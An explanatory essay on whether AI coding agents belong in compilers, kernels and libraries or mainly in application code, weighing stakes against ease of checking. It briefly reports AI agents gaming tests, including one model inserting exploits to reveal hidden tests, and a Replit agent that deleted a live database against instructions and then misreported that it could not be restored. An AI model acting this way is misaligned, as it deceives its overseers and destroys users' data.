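# Are AI coding agents suited to compilers, libraries and browsers, or mainly to low-stakes application code?

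## What separates foundational software from application code, and how coding agents work

A coding agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a software project. It reads the code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges that the task is done. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* places the shift to such tools in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code in February and GitHub and OpenAI released their own agents in May.

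Many programmers accept agent-written code in a sales dashboard or a staff rota but refuse it in compilers, libraries, runtimes and browsers, because so much other software depends on them. Others disagree with this division because a compiler or a browser often comes with an exact specification and thousands of ready-made tests that anyone can use to check an agent's work.

### Foundational software and application code

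Foundational software is software that programmers use to build other software, or that other software runs on. A compiler, for example, translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor executes, and usually rearranges the program to make it faster. A compiler that crashes on a valid program is a nuisance, but a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently turns a valid program into machine code that does the wrong thing, is worse because the programmer then searches correct source code for an error that is in the compiler.

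A library is ready-made code that other programs call to do a particular job, such as decoding an image or encrypting a connection. A runtime gives a running program memory, access to files and the network, and, in languages like JavaScript, the machinery that executes its code. Node.js and Bun are both runtimes, and Bun's creator used agents to port it to another programming language in 2026. A browser engine takes the text of a web page, works out where each heading and picture goes, draws the result, runs the page's scripts, and keeps one site from reading another site's data. Databases and operating-system kernels are also foundational software.

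Application code is what an organisation or group writes for its own use or service. A typical business dashboard has a page of charts and tables, a server program that handles the page's requests, database queries, a login, and the organisation's own rules (regional managers see only their own region, refunds count against the month of sale). Little of this is difficult computer science. Most of the code connects components that other people wrote, and a dashboard of a few thousand lines may rely on a browser, a database and a kernel totalling tens of millions of lines.

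The most obvious difference is that more programs depend on foundational software than on application code. A fault in a library reaches every program that includes it, while a fault in a dashboard affects only the people who use it. Programs often include a library indirectly, through other libraries, so the owners of an affected system may not know they are running it. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, left servers at a great many companies open to takeover, and some of those companies had trouble finding where they used the library.

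Foundational software also tends to last longer than application code, though this difference is less clear-cut. The GCC compiler dates from 1987 and the Linux kernel from 1991, and people still change both every day, so each change has to make sense to maintainers who will read it years later. Companies tend to discard dashboards when the business changes, but they occasionally keep business code for forty years, as many banks have done with their COBOL programs.

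Foundational software also tends to have a more exact written specification than application code. Standards bodies publish many hundreds of pages each for C, JavaScript and HTML, and the JavaScript standard even defines the result of adding a number to a piece of text. A dashboard's specification may be a one-line email asking for revenue by region, and the developer would have to ask the finance department whether that includes returned goods. But the standards don't cover everything. The C standard deliberately leaves the outcome of some faulty programs undefined, no standard sets how fast a compiler's output should run, and users come to rely on undocumented quirks.

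Failures also differ in how visible they are. Users quickly report a dead button on a dashboard, though they may not notice a wrong total in a chart. A compiler bug shows up in someone else's program, perhaps only at one optimisation setting, and a memory error in a library can cause no symptoms until an attacker finds it.

Errors in foundational code are more damaging because many programs depend on it, it stays in use for a long time, and its failures can be hidden. But an exact specification makes those errors easier to catch before release. Much of the disagreement over agents is about which effect is larger.

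Some software fits neither group well. Application code can be high-stakes, though the debate often treats "application code" and "low-stakes code" as the same category. A payment system belongs to one company, but other systems depend on it, some of its rules are exact (the books must balance to the cent), and an error moves real money. A hospital's booking app is ordinary code, made up of forms and a calendar, but a lost appointment can delay a diagnosis. Alberto Chierici, who wrote the Gradient Institute explainer, gives a smaller example. He built an app for his wife that stores some health data on the device, encrypts other data before it leaves, and lets her share parts of it with a health adviser under European privacy law. Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, finished a feature for it in about an hour and a half, after earlier models had struggled. No other software depends on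 the app, but its data are sensitive, and a flaw in its encryption would not show on the screen.

### The agent's working loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, which Anthropic calls the harness, carries out actions on its behalf. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, the current folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user or outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in the folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

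The loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool. The harness treats that reply as the end of the job and returns control to the user. The agent therefore determines when it has finished, and a message like "I added the architecture.md you asked for" ends the loop whether or not the file is any good.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and rerun the tests.

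Every command's output takes up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the window fills, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. An agent working on a codebase the size of a browser therefore relies on notes and the parts of the code it has looked up.

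Within the loop, the agent gets most of its feedback on its edits from the commands it runs. Suppose the task is to speed up a sorting function, and the only test checks that the output has as many items as the input. An edit that skips the sorting would pass the test and run faster than any real solution, and nothing in the result would prompt the agent to look further.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set sixteen agents to write a C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he reports that most of his effort went into the tests and feedback around the agents. He wanted a nearly perfect verifier, because "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he tightened the automatic checks to block changes that caused these regressions.

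Much also depended on how the tests reported their results. Left alone, an agent would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a sample of 1% or 10% of them. Some models try to get information about the tests directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 OpenAI model, included exploits in its submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

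### Ways of checking code

A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It covers the cases its author thought of. A conformance suite is a set of tests that any correct implementation of a specification should pass, whatever language it is written in. JavaScript has a public one, Test262, with tens of thousands of tests.

An oracle is any independent way to check whether a program's output is right, often an older program that people already trust. Carlini used GCC this way. His test harness built most of the Linux kernel with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so if the kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in the part the new compiler had built.

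Differential testing gives two implementations the same input and treats any difference in output as a sign of a bug. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, often malformed ones, to find crashes or wrong results. Crashes are easy to detect automatically, but wrong results are hard to detect automatically without an oracle to compare them with, so engineers often combine fuzzing with differential testing.

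Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that code meets a written specification. Tests and fuzzing only sample a program's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover every input the specification allows, though not requirements the specification leaves out.

Application developers can use most of these methods too, but they usually lack the oracle. A custom dashboard, for example, has no other implementation to compare against, and the expected values in its tests come from whoever wrote the tests, which may well be the agent.

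### Vibe coding, human review and tests alone

The debate about coding agents often conflates practices that give very different grounds for trusting the code. Vibe coding, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, means accepting a model's code without reading it and judging it only by how the program behaves. For example, someone might describe a web page, look at the result, and ask for a bigger button. Gradient Institute considers this valuable for prototypes, internal tools and personal projects, but warns that a program that appears to work may be insecure or hard to maintain. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, nearly 77% of developers said vibe coding was not part of their professional work.

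When a person reviews an agent's work, the agent typically submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone examines before it goes into the project. GitHub's agent does this. The review can be a line-by-line reading or a glance at a summary. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph, and Osmani now has agents sort his own queue of incoming pull requests. Recent versions of Claude Code also start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. A reviewer may therefore see nothing until the change is complete.

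Carlini's compiler is an example of agent work that only automated tests check. A short script started a new session whenever an agent finished a task, and it ran for two weeks without active human intervention. Carlini put his own effort into the tests. He used to work as a penetration tester, breaking into companies' products to find their weaknesses, and he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never verified themselves. He warns that a clean test run tempts people to think the work is finished, which he says it seldom is. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends a second agent as code reviewer, on the ground that one with fresh context is less biased, but this does not add a human reviewer.

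Neither vibe coding nor a run like Carlini's requires anyone to read the code, but Carlini had much stronger evidence that the code worked. His compiler had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, while a vibe coder has only a screen that looks right. Both can be criticized for leaving code unread, but only vibe coding also leaves it unchecked.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

According to Gradient Institute, the best models solved about a third of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later. Because they now solve nearly all of that benchmark, the time horizon is a more informative measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take human experts, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert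 two hours. Success rates can still vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded at every attempt on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed at every attempt on another third.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models were still gaining quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that these gains were getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.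 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were off by as much as different people's times vary.

METR's human experts started each task without prior context, as a new hire or contractor would. Someone who has maintained a compiler for ten years would be a harder comparison. Agents also do worse where no program can score the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's capability index,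 but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Inside the AI companies, the gains are large but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It succeeds less often without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates that in October agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. By type of work, the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Serving code is more like foundational software than application code such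 as a dashboard, but one company's estimate for its own systems is weak evidence about compilers or browsers.

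## The view that agents should be kept to low-stakes code

The best-known statement of this view comes from Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel and still has final say over what goes into it. At an open-source conference in Seoul in November 2025, he said that vibe coding "may be a horrible, horrible idea from a maintenance standpoint" for anyone trying to make a product, according to Gizmodo's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Is Sort of Okay With Vibe Coding, Actually*. He also scoffed at people who hope to build billion-dollar companies on vibe coding.

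Torvalds liked vibe coding for beginners, though. He had learned to program by typing in listings from computer magazines, and computers have become much more complicated since then. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Says Vibe Coding is Fine For Getting Started* reports that he thought it could give newcomers a way in, and that he was not using AI to write code himself. It's FOSS's history of his opinions, *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, sums up his position that month as approval for people learning to code, but "not for anything that actually mattered".

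Torvalds's objection was about maintenance. By the time kernel code needs changing, the person who wrote it may have left years ago. Whoever changes it has to work out why it was written that way, and with vibe-coded software nobody ever knew. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds gives approval to "vibe coding"* took his remarks as advice against any AI-assisted coding in the kernel, which is broader than the words Gizmodo quotes. On the kernel's mailing list the same month, he argued that the rules should treat AI like any other tool. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him from that discussion. He conceded that AI could make results "potentially much more subtle" but denied that this was a new problem.

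### How Torvalds's position changed in 2026

In January 2026 Torvalds vibe-coded part of a hobby project, a tool for displaying audio samples, in Python, a language he says he hardly knows. On 14 July someone on a kernel mailing list remarked that a position under discussion seemed hostile to language models. Torvalds replied that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects", and that anyone who minded could fork it (copy the code and develop their own version) or walk away. Virtualization Review's *Linux Creator Plants Foot on AI Open Source Contribution Issue* quotes him calling AI clearly useful, which he said might not have been so clear "even just a year ago". He also said it could be a painful tool, because it made more work for maintainers and kept finding embarrassing bugs.

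By August he was using it on the kernel. AI did much of the tedious work in a long hunt for a bug in an Intel graphics driver. Several of its replies called the bug unsolvable and suggested writing a report instead, but it kept adding debugging code when he pushed, as he wrote in a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces.

In October Torvalds published eight patches to the kernel code that serves cached file data from memory. When many threads read the same file, each one updates a shared counter before and after copying the data, which slows them all down. His patches let a reader copy the data without touching the counter. To make that safe, the kernel waits a short time before reusing memory that has left the cache. On his laptop, with some security protections switched off, eight threads went from about 10 million reads a second to 30 to 33 million. *Linus Torvalds Says He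 Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds took the measurements himself and credited Claude Code, working under his direction, with the code, the test programs and the review behind a list of known problems. The patches have no target release. The stakes are much higher than for a guitar-pedal visualizer, because a mistake in the waiting period could let one program read another's data.

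Linus Torvalds said at a conference in Prague that he really likes using AI, but he also told the audience to be "very careful using AI when you're doing something real and important", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026).

Between November 2025 and October 2026 he changed both his estimate of how useful AI is and his own habits. He still defends vibe coding as a way for newcomers to enjoy programming, and he still believes in taking care with software that matters. His November and July statements are compatible because the first was about products whose code nobody understands and the second was about a tool that a developer directs. His current views don't support keeping agents out of foundational software altogether, and his earlier views may not have either.

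AI-assisted work on the Linux kernel had mixed results in 2026. It's FOSS reports that in May Linus Torvalds complained that a release candidate, a test version of the next kernel, was bloated with pointless pull requests, many of them trivial fixes from AI-assisted bug hunting. In July he said that it could take hours to tell an invented bug report from a real one. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) describes how, by November, he was drawing attention to the many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* adds that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that safely runs small programs inside it.

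Fixes to a test version are usually small, and the kernel's rules require a human contributor to review each one and take responsibility for it. But these fixes still go into one of the most widely used foundational software projects. Torvalds said in Prague that some subsystem maintainers now also expect a patch to go through Sashiko, an AI reviewer, before they accept it.

In Prague, Torvalds also complained about "mindless band-aid kind of patches". If a driver crashes because a value is missing, such a patch prevents the crash without fixing whatever lost the value. InternetUA's *Творець Linux Лінус Торвальдс пояснив свій підхід до використання ШІ* (2026) reports that he thinks the main limit is now people's capacity to check changes properly without exhausting themselves. *Linus Torvalds (56 años), creador de Linux, estalla contra la IA* (González, 2026) reports that in late November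 he lost his temper over an update and told the developer to tell his AI companion to get its act together.

### Ng's ranking and other places to draw the line

In his letter *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, ranks software work by how much coding agents speed it up. He says they speed up frontend development the most, followed by backend, infrastructure and research.

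The frontend is the part of a website that runs in the user's browser, and the backend is the set of server programs that answer the page's requests. Agents are proficient in popular frontend languages and frameworks, and they can open a page they have just built, see what is wrong and try again. Ng finds that on the backend, developers have to steer the model towards corner cases that could cause subtle bugs or security flaws. A backend bug can also corrupt a database so that it occasionally returns wrong results, which is harder to trace than a broken page.

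For infrastructure, Ng's example is an online shop that must serve 10,000 active users with 99.99% reliability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. He rarely trusts models with critical decisions about such systems. Good infrastructure often takes a period of testing and experimentation, which faster coding does little to shorten. Finding a small network misconfiguration can also take deep expertise. Ng puts research last because so much of it is not coding.

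This ranking supports the low-stakes view less than it seems to. Ng is measuring speed, and slower work may still be correct. Frontend and backend are both usually application code, so the subtle bugs, security flaws and data loss he worries about arise in supposedly safe code. He uses "infrastructure" to mean running online services, and he doesn't mention compilers or libraries. His undated letter also ranks research last and says agents help with it only marginally, which no longer fits OpenAI's estimates for October 2026.

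Others draw the line by how long the code has to last. Steve Krouse, who runs the coding platform Val Town, argued in July 2025 that vibe coding is perfect for prototypes and throwaway projects because "It's only legacy code if you have to maintain it!" In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says the worst case is a non-programmer vibe coding a large project that they intend to keep. Someone who doesn't understand the code can only ask AI to fix it, which Krouse compares to paying off one credit card with another. Michael Truell, the chief executive of Cursor, made a similar argument in December 2025. Slashdot's *Cursor CEO Warns Vibe Coding Builds 'Shaky Foundations' That Eventually Crumble* reports that he thought vibe coding might suit mocking up a game or website, but likened it to putting up walls and a roof without knowing about the wiring. Cursor sells an AI code editor to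 programmers who look at the code, so the distinction also suits his business.

Doug Belshaw, a blogger who says he is no expert, comes closest to separating foundational software from application code. He distinguishes between infrastructure, libraries, applications, and the small scripts and dashboards that organisations rely on, and says AI does not belong equally in all of them.

Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher built Pi, the harness inside the popular agent OpenClaw, and use AI for drudge work in their own projects. In May 2026 they warned that companies were accepting outages, security holes and technical debt in exchange for short-term productivity (Mims, 2026, *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*). Zechner thinks agents are better at writing new programs than at assessing and upgrading existing ones, and that they become less useful once a program reaches a certain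 size and complexity. That would count against using them on a bank's old business software as well as on an old compiler. As an example, he blames AI-written code for the flickering display and heavy memory use of Claude Code, which Anthropic builds with its own agents. Catherine Wu, Claude Code's head of product, attributes the flicker to a team that moved fast and prioritized new features, though both explanations could be true.

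Even OpenAI, which sells a coding agent, takes more care where the stakes are higher. Rohan Varma, who leads the team behind the agent, Codex, told Mims that it can check its own code for security problems and test a website as a person would. But human engineers are still responsible for reviewing whatever AI writes for critical infrastructure that serves millions of people.

### Why the number of dependents matters

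The case for treating foundational software differently begins with how often it runs, because the same failure rate produces more failures in code that is used more. As an invented example, suppose a piece of code fails once in every 100,000 uses. In a dashboard used 1,000 times a day, it fails once every 100 days. In a library called 10 billion times a day, it fails 100,000 times a day. To match the dashboard's one failure in 100 days, the library could fail only once in a trillion calls. An agent whose work is good enough for the dashboard may therefore fall far short of what the library needs.

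Silent failures do more harm. When a call crashes, somebody complains and the maintainers can withdraw the new version. But if each failure is a slightly wrong number that the calling program stores and passes on, and nobody notices for a month, the library will have scattered 3 million wrong results through other people's data. Releasing a corrected version won't repair those results.

Foundational software also has to be maintained for a long time, which raises the problem Torvalds had in mind. An agent's session ends with its task, and any reasons for its choices that it didn't record in the code, notes or commit message are lost to later maintainers, even if the code passes its tests.

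Attackers are a further risk because they choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose the library fails only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. At 10 billion calls a day with random numbers, that number would take about five million years to come up. An attacker who has read the source code can send it on the first try, and the same attack will work on every unpatched system that passes outside data to the library. The reward for finding such a flaw grows with the number of systems that depend on the library.

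All of this would be just as true if people wrote every line, so it is a reason to check all foundational software more thoroughly. Anyone who concludes that agents should stay out of it has to show that agents leave faults more often than people do, or that their faults are harder to catch. Torvalds said "I think we're doing just fine at making mistakes on our own" when an interviewer asked him in December 2023 about the risk of hallucinated code in the kernel.

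The volume of agents' work is another argument for keeping them to low-stakes code, even if they make no more mistakes per line than people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project's maintainers can review 100 patches a week properly, and that agents raise the number of submissions from 80 to 300. The maintainers then have to turn most of them away, let the queue grow, or check each one less carefully. Torvalds pointed to this problem in his remarks about review capacity, and it is more serious for a kernel than for a dashboard that has one developer and no queue. But the argument supports limiting submissions or finding better ways to check them, and it would apply equally to a sudden crowd of human volunteers.

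### Wide use also brings faults to light

The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. At 100,000 failures a day, the library fails more than once a second, so a new fault becomes apparent almost at once. If users report only one failure in a thousand, the library's maintainers get 100 reports on the first day, while the dashboard's developer would wait about 270 years on average for one. Many faults in little-used software persist because few people encounter them.

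Wide use also makes careful checking worth paying for. Suppose $1 million of extra testing would find and remove the fault. Over a year, that would prevent 36.5 million failures in the library, at less than three cents each, but only three or four in the dashboard, at more than $270,000 each, which no sensible company would pay. Foundational software could therefore be the better place for agents, if someone pays for the checking.

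Many widely used libraries depend on a few volunteers, and the companies that rely on them often don't help pay for their upkeep. Heavy use is also a poor way to find the faults that most worry people who would keep agents to low-stakes code. Silent errors produce few reports, and ordinary traffic may never contain the input an attacker would choose. The Log4j flaw was in public source code for eight years before it was discovered.

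Agents may help with these faults, because they can read code that no one has looked at for years. In Prague, Torvalds said AI tools find real security problems, including defects in old drivers that have long been out of use. Maintainers could accept that help and still refuse large agent-written features.

### Is application code low-stakes?

Keeping agents to application code protects people only if mistakes there do little harm. In the arithmetic above, every failure counts equally, whether it is a bad result in a dashboard or in a library. But an application failure that publishes a customer's passport does much more harm than a bad dashboard result, and its effects are hard to reverse.

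Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said that AI wrote all of its code. The security firm Wiz found a misconfigured database that let anyone on the internet read and change all its contents. According to the journalist wiwi (2026), in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, the database exposed 1.5 million API tokens (credentials that let programs use an account), 35,000 email addresses and many private messages between agents. An outsider could have posted as any agent on the site. The founder's account leaves little doubt that AI produced the software. But people left databases open to the internet long before coding agents existed, and checking the permissions would have caught the mistake whether a person or an agent made it.

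Lovable lets people build apps by describing them to an AI. Researchers examined 159,041 Lovable apps and found that about 4,000, or one in forty, leaked private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*. These apps didn't properly control who could read the data, and a failure in thousands of apps is unlikely to come down to a few careless owners. The count doesn't show that AI made leaks more common, because it includes no comparable set of small apps that people wrote by hand. Many of these apps might not exist without Lovable, so AI may have increased the number of leaks without increasing the share of apps that leak.

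The November 2026 leak from Grok Build, the coding agent from Elon Musk's AI company, is weaker evidence against AI-written code. Without logging in, outsiders could open more than 35,000 apps built with it, many of which contained customer data. Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss hosting firm, blames the way the apps were shared in its account, *Grok Build*, and Fadilpašić (2026) blames default options in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, so the apps' code might have done exactly what its owners asked.

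RedAccess, an Israeli security company, had described a similar problem by June, as wiwi also reports. It found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets, of which about 5,000 held sensitive company information such as medical records, financial data and customer-service conversations. The company's chief executive said the apps' privacy settings made them public by default. AI contributes indirectly in such cases by letting people with no security training publish working software. They can't tell from a working page that strangers can open it too.

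In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents work on from the live ones. Because of that confirmation, AI's role is better established here than in the data leaks. But Replit had also given an experimental tool the power to delete live data, and a tired human programmer with that access could have done the same.

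Evidence about outages is thinner. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes a senior Silicon Valley engineer who said that features he had generated with Claude Code crashed his company's product twice. He said his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again, and that he had never had such quality problems before. He blamed bugs that were hard to spot in reasonable-looking code, and his own temptation to skip the review. He now writes most code by hand and uses AI for narrow jobs like tests and throwaway scripts. Newport doesn't name him or the product, so outsiders can't check whether the generated code caused the crashes.

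The replies to Newport's essay are also anecdotal, and they disagree. A developer who works on reinsurance contracts wrote that Claude Code failed every time on his company's complicated and messy code. In the biggest task he gave it, the change worked for the case at hand and broke all the others. Another developer had built several new projects with Claude Code since the start of the year, using a second agent to review its work, and said that all of them were running fine and a few were bringing in real revenue. Both developers were working on application code, and the age and messiness of the existing code seem to have mattered more than how much other software depended on it, roughly as Zechner would predict.

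The leaks also make dependents harder to count. A dashboard with fifty users has few dependents, but the tool that generated it may have produced thousands of others with the same weakness. Tools like Lovable and Grok Build are foundational software, because people use them to build other software. Changing an unsafe default in such a tool protects every new app, much as fixing a library protects every program that updates. Faults already copied into separate apps are harder to remove, because each owner may have to find and fix their own copy, and an owner who vibe-coded the app has probably never looked at the code.

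## The view that what matters is whether the result can be checked

Other programmers decide where to use agents by asking first how easily someone can tell whether the software works, and then how much depends on it. By the first test, a compiler may suit a coding agent better than a dashboard does.

Willison (2025) reports in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* that he asked an agent to translate an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript. An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into the tree of headings, paragraphs and links that a browser draws. He typed eight prompts, and about four hours after having the idea, he had 9,000 lines of JavaScript that passed 9,200 tests from a public conformance suite. He concluded that anyone who can reduce a problem to a robust test suite can hand it to an agent with a high degree of confidence.

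Agents had also written most of the Python original. Emil Stenström built it with them in his spare time over a couple of months, and chose the problem because the test suite already existed. The HTML standard specifies how to parse even a broken page, so every input has a right answer. He explains in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that an agent working alone needs some way to track its progress, which a complete suite provides. When Stenström ran the suite on other parsers, none passed 90% of it. The comparison favours a parser that agents wrote against that suite, but even the suite's own reference parser passed only 88%.

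Coding models also get more practice at testable work, because developers train them partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team behind the Qwen models, reports that test results worked as a reward for fixing faults in existing projects but were not enough for web pages. For those, the team built an automatic judge that clicks through each page in a live browser and scores its layout and usability as well as its functions.

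Another problem with business apps is that the requirements may exist only in somebody's head. The Qwen team points out that people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. A sales manager who asks for revenue by region might not realize that she means the customer's region, not the salesperson's, until she sees a sale to a Bristol customer listed under Leeds, where the salesperson works.

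### Stakes against ease of checking

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | A compiler | Access rules in a hospital booking app |
| Low stakes | A file-format converter | An internal dashboard |

Engineers can check a C compiler with large existing test suites and by differential testing against GCC on randomly generated programs. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, as long as the random programs avoid behavior that the C standard leaves undefined.

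The hospital's access rules are hard to check because somebody has to decide what they should be, and because the booking screen looks the same whether they are right or wrong. A receptionist needs to see the time of an appointment, but perhaps not the reason for it. A father can book for his seven-year-old, but at some age she gains the right to see a doctor without his knowing. If there were ten roles, eight kinds of record and four actions, an agent could test all 320 combinations in seconds, but someone at the hospital would have to supply the right answer for each.

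Someone moving their own notes from one file format to another can convert a file there and back and compare the result with the original. If the converter fails, they still have the original.

People have nothing to compare an internal dashboard's numbers with, and a wrong number can look ordinary. Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports that every agent-led data analysis he had seen by mid-2026 was bogus. He describes an agent, running Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, that concluded one task was using 514% of a resource. That figure is obviously impossible, but people might have presented a wrong figure of 51% without noticing the error.

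People who sort software by stakes would limit agents to the bottom row, where the stakes are low, while people who sort it by ease of checking would use them first in the left-hand column, where results are easy to check. The two groups agree about the converter and the hospital, and disagree mainly about the compiler. The second group expects more mistakes from an agent on the dashboard, but may well use one anyway because the mistakes would do little harm.

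The columns fit individual requirements better than whole programs. It is easy to check whether a compiled program prints the right answer, but hard to check whether the compiler's error messages would help a beginner. People can also move work from the right column to the left by writing down what they require. Once the hospital has agreed on its 320 answers, its access rules are easier to check than a compiler.

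### Luu, Malis and Lattner

Luu's essay *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* takes its title from something often said by Michael Malis, who has spent much of 2026 using agents to rebuild the Postgres database in Rust. Luu himself would replace "should" with "can". He concedes that almost all such rewrites are slop, and that he would have dismissed this one if he hadn't known Malis. But he argues that a builder who tests and benchmarks reasonably well can still make something good enough to use. As evidence of good testing, Luu lists bugs that Malis's work exposed in Postgres itself, including an overflow in its money type and a caching fault that could return wrong results from JSON queries.

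Luu's confidence comes from working at Centaur, a small maker of x86 processors, until 2013. About 20 designers and 20 test engineers shared roughly 1,000 machines that constantly generated and ran tests. The team wrote almost no tests by hand and did not review code by default. Luu says they put about 55% of their effort into testing and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He has since tried the method on every kind of software people told him it couldn't work for, and says it worked each time.

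Centaur is good evidence that a team can do without routine code review. But a processor is relatively easy to check, which puts it far to the left in the table, because Intel's manuals define what each x86 instruction does and Intel's own chips can serve as oracles. The example also doesn't justify dropping review without doing the testing.

Luu doesn't think agents can do that testing unaided. In mid-2026 he found their default tests poor. The fuzzers they wrote missed basic cases but still found real bugs within minutes. He warns that when agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything nobody has constrained soon gets worse. After trying GPT-6 Astra later in the year, he thought the gap between what models could build and what they could verify without much help was growing. The Qwen team reached a similar conclusion from its work on training. If both are right, builders' skill at testing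 increasingly limits how ambitious their projects can be.

By April, Malis had stopped reading most of his agents' code. In *pgrust*, on his blog malisper.me, he compares this to running a company of 120 people, where he set guardrails and watched for trouble because he couldn't read everything. Ease of checking doesn't explain why Codex took longer to add comments on tables, a tiny feature, than to add most of the support for JSON, since he could compare both with Postgres. He thought this was because small features often require changes to existing code, while large ones can be mostly new.

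Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, agrees that agents do best where success is measurable. In February, he reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler and called the compiler a milestone (Lattner, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He found a competent textbook design with nothing novel in it, and several choices that seemed to aim at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. He argues that compilers suit agents because they have clear layers and consistent names, and because there is a definite answer to whether something works.

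Lattner expects agents to take over much of the implementation, especially rewrites and migrations. People would spend more time deciding what to build, choosing abstractions and keeping the result manageable. AI amplifies both good and bad structure, so he tells his own engineers to invest in documentation and clear interfaces, and holds them as responsible for AI-assisted work as for code they wrote by hand. He also wonders who will maintain all the new software. His views support unattended agents less than his praise for the compiler might suggest.

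### Proof as the strictest check

Advocates of formal verification want a check that covers every input. For most software, this used to cost more than the bugs would have. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day for every line of C.

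Kleppmann expects AI to change that calculation, because language models are getting good at writing proofs. Their mistakes in proofs do little harm, since a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the agent has to try again. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide the process, but Kleppmann thought it could become fully automatic within a few years. He would then prefer AI code that had been proved correct to handwritten code.

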